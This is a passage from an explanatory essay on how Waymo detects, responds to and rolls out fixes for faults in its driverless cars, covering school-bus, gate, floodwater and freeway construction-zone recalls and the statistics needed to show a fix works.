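Since a canary release will miss some faults, developers have to keep monitoring after full release by comparing the rates of particular events before and after each update. Waymo's engineers found the school-bus fault this way, when they investigated an increase in cars passing buses whose stop arms were out. Outside observers also matter, because a car that wrongly decides to drive on will not flag that decision as an error. Austin's school buses had cameras, and the federal investigation began with a media report.

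Once a developer finds a fault, it can fix the software, roll back to an older version, limit the policy to a narrower domain, or supervise it more closely. Waymo's recall reports show how much the speed of the response can vary. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) concerns collisions with gates and chains, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns a car that drove into floodwater.

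| Fault | Earliest event listed | First response listed | Fix on all cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting gates and chains | 4 December 2022 | Software updates, in progress by May 2024 | 26 December 2024 |
| Passing school buses | 22 September 2025 | Software fix from 5 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | Limits on freeway driving, after a review began on 20 April | 29 June 2026 |
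| Driving into floodwater on faster roads | 20 April 2026 | Limits on where and when cars drive, the same day | In development on 6 May 2026 |

Rollback works only if an older version lacks the fault. The school-bus behaviour first appeared with the August release, so Waymo could in principle have returned to the previous version while it worked on a fix, though it would have lost the August release's improvements. The flooding recall covers software going back to March 2022, which leaves no obvious version to return to. Waymo could still keep its cars away from roads that might flood, and did so within hours.

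Rolling out a repair gradually protects the public if the fix is faulty, but it also leaves a known fault on the road for longer. The new software for gates and chains took seven weeks to reach the whole fleet, and the last of the 16 collisions in that recall report happened during those weeks.

Agreeing to Austin's request to keep the cars off the road while school buses were running would also have been a demotion. Waymo had some reason to refuse, because Austin's bus cameras record about 7,000 illegal passes a year, nearly all by human drivers, and some of Waymo's passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead. But nobody has published how often Waymo's cars meet stopped buses, so it's hard to say whether they or human drivers are more likely to pass one illegally. The restriction would have been temporary and easy to reverse. Five months later, Waymo restricted its cars after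 a single flooding incident, which makes it harder to see why it hadn't done the same after a dozen citations for passing school buses. A rule written before release, such as a number of violations that triggers a restriction, would have made the decision less open to dispute.

Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that on 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on the state's freeways, calling it an imminent hazard to public safety, after more of the company's cars drove into construction zones. Waymo had resumed freeway driving in June with software meant to fix this problem. The new incidents may have had the same cause or a different one. Waymo then stopped carrying passengers on freeways in its other markets. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026)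 reports that the company will continue testing with trained specialists, so its freeway driving has in effect returned to supervised operation.

The restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. A larger fleet needs more evidence of a correction because it encounters more construction zones. By the rule of three, if the cars passed 300 zones without an error, Waymo could be about 95% confident that they enter fewer than one in 100. A driverless fleet that encountered 1,000 zones a week could still enter up to ten of them. To show that this fleet would enter fewer than one a week, Waymo would need about 3,000 passes without an error.
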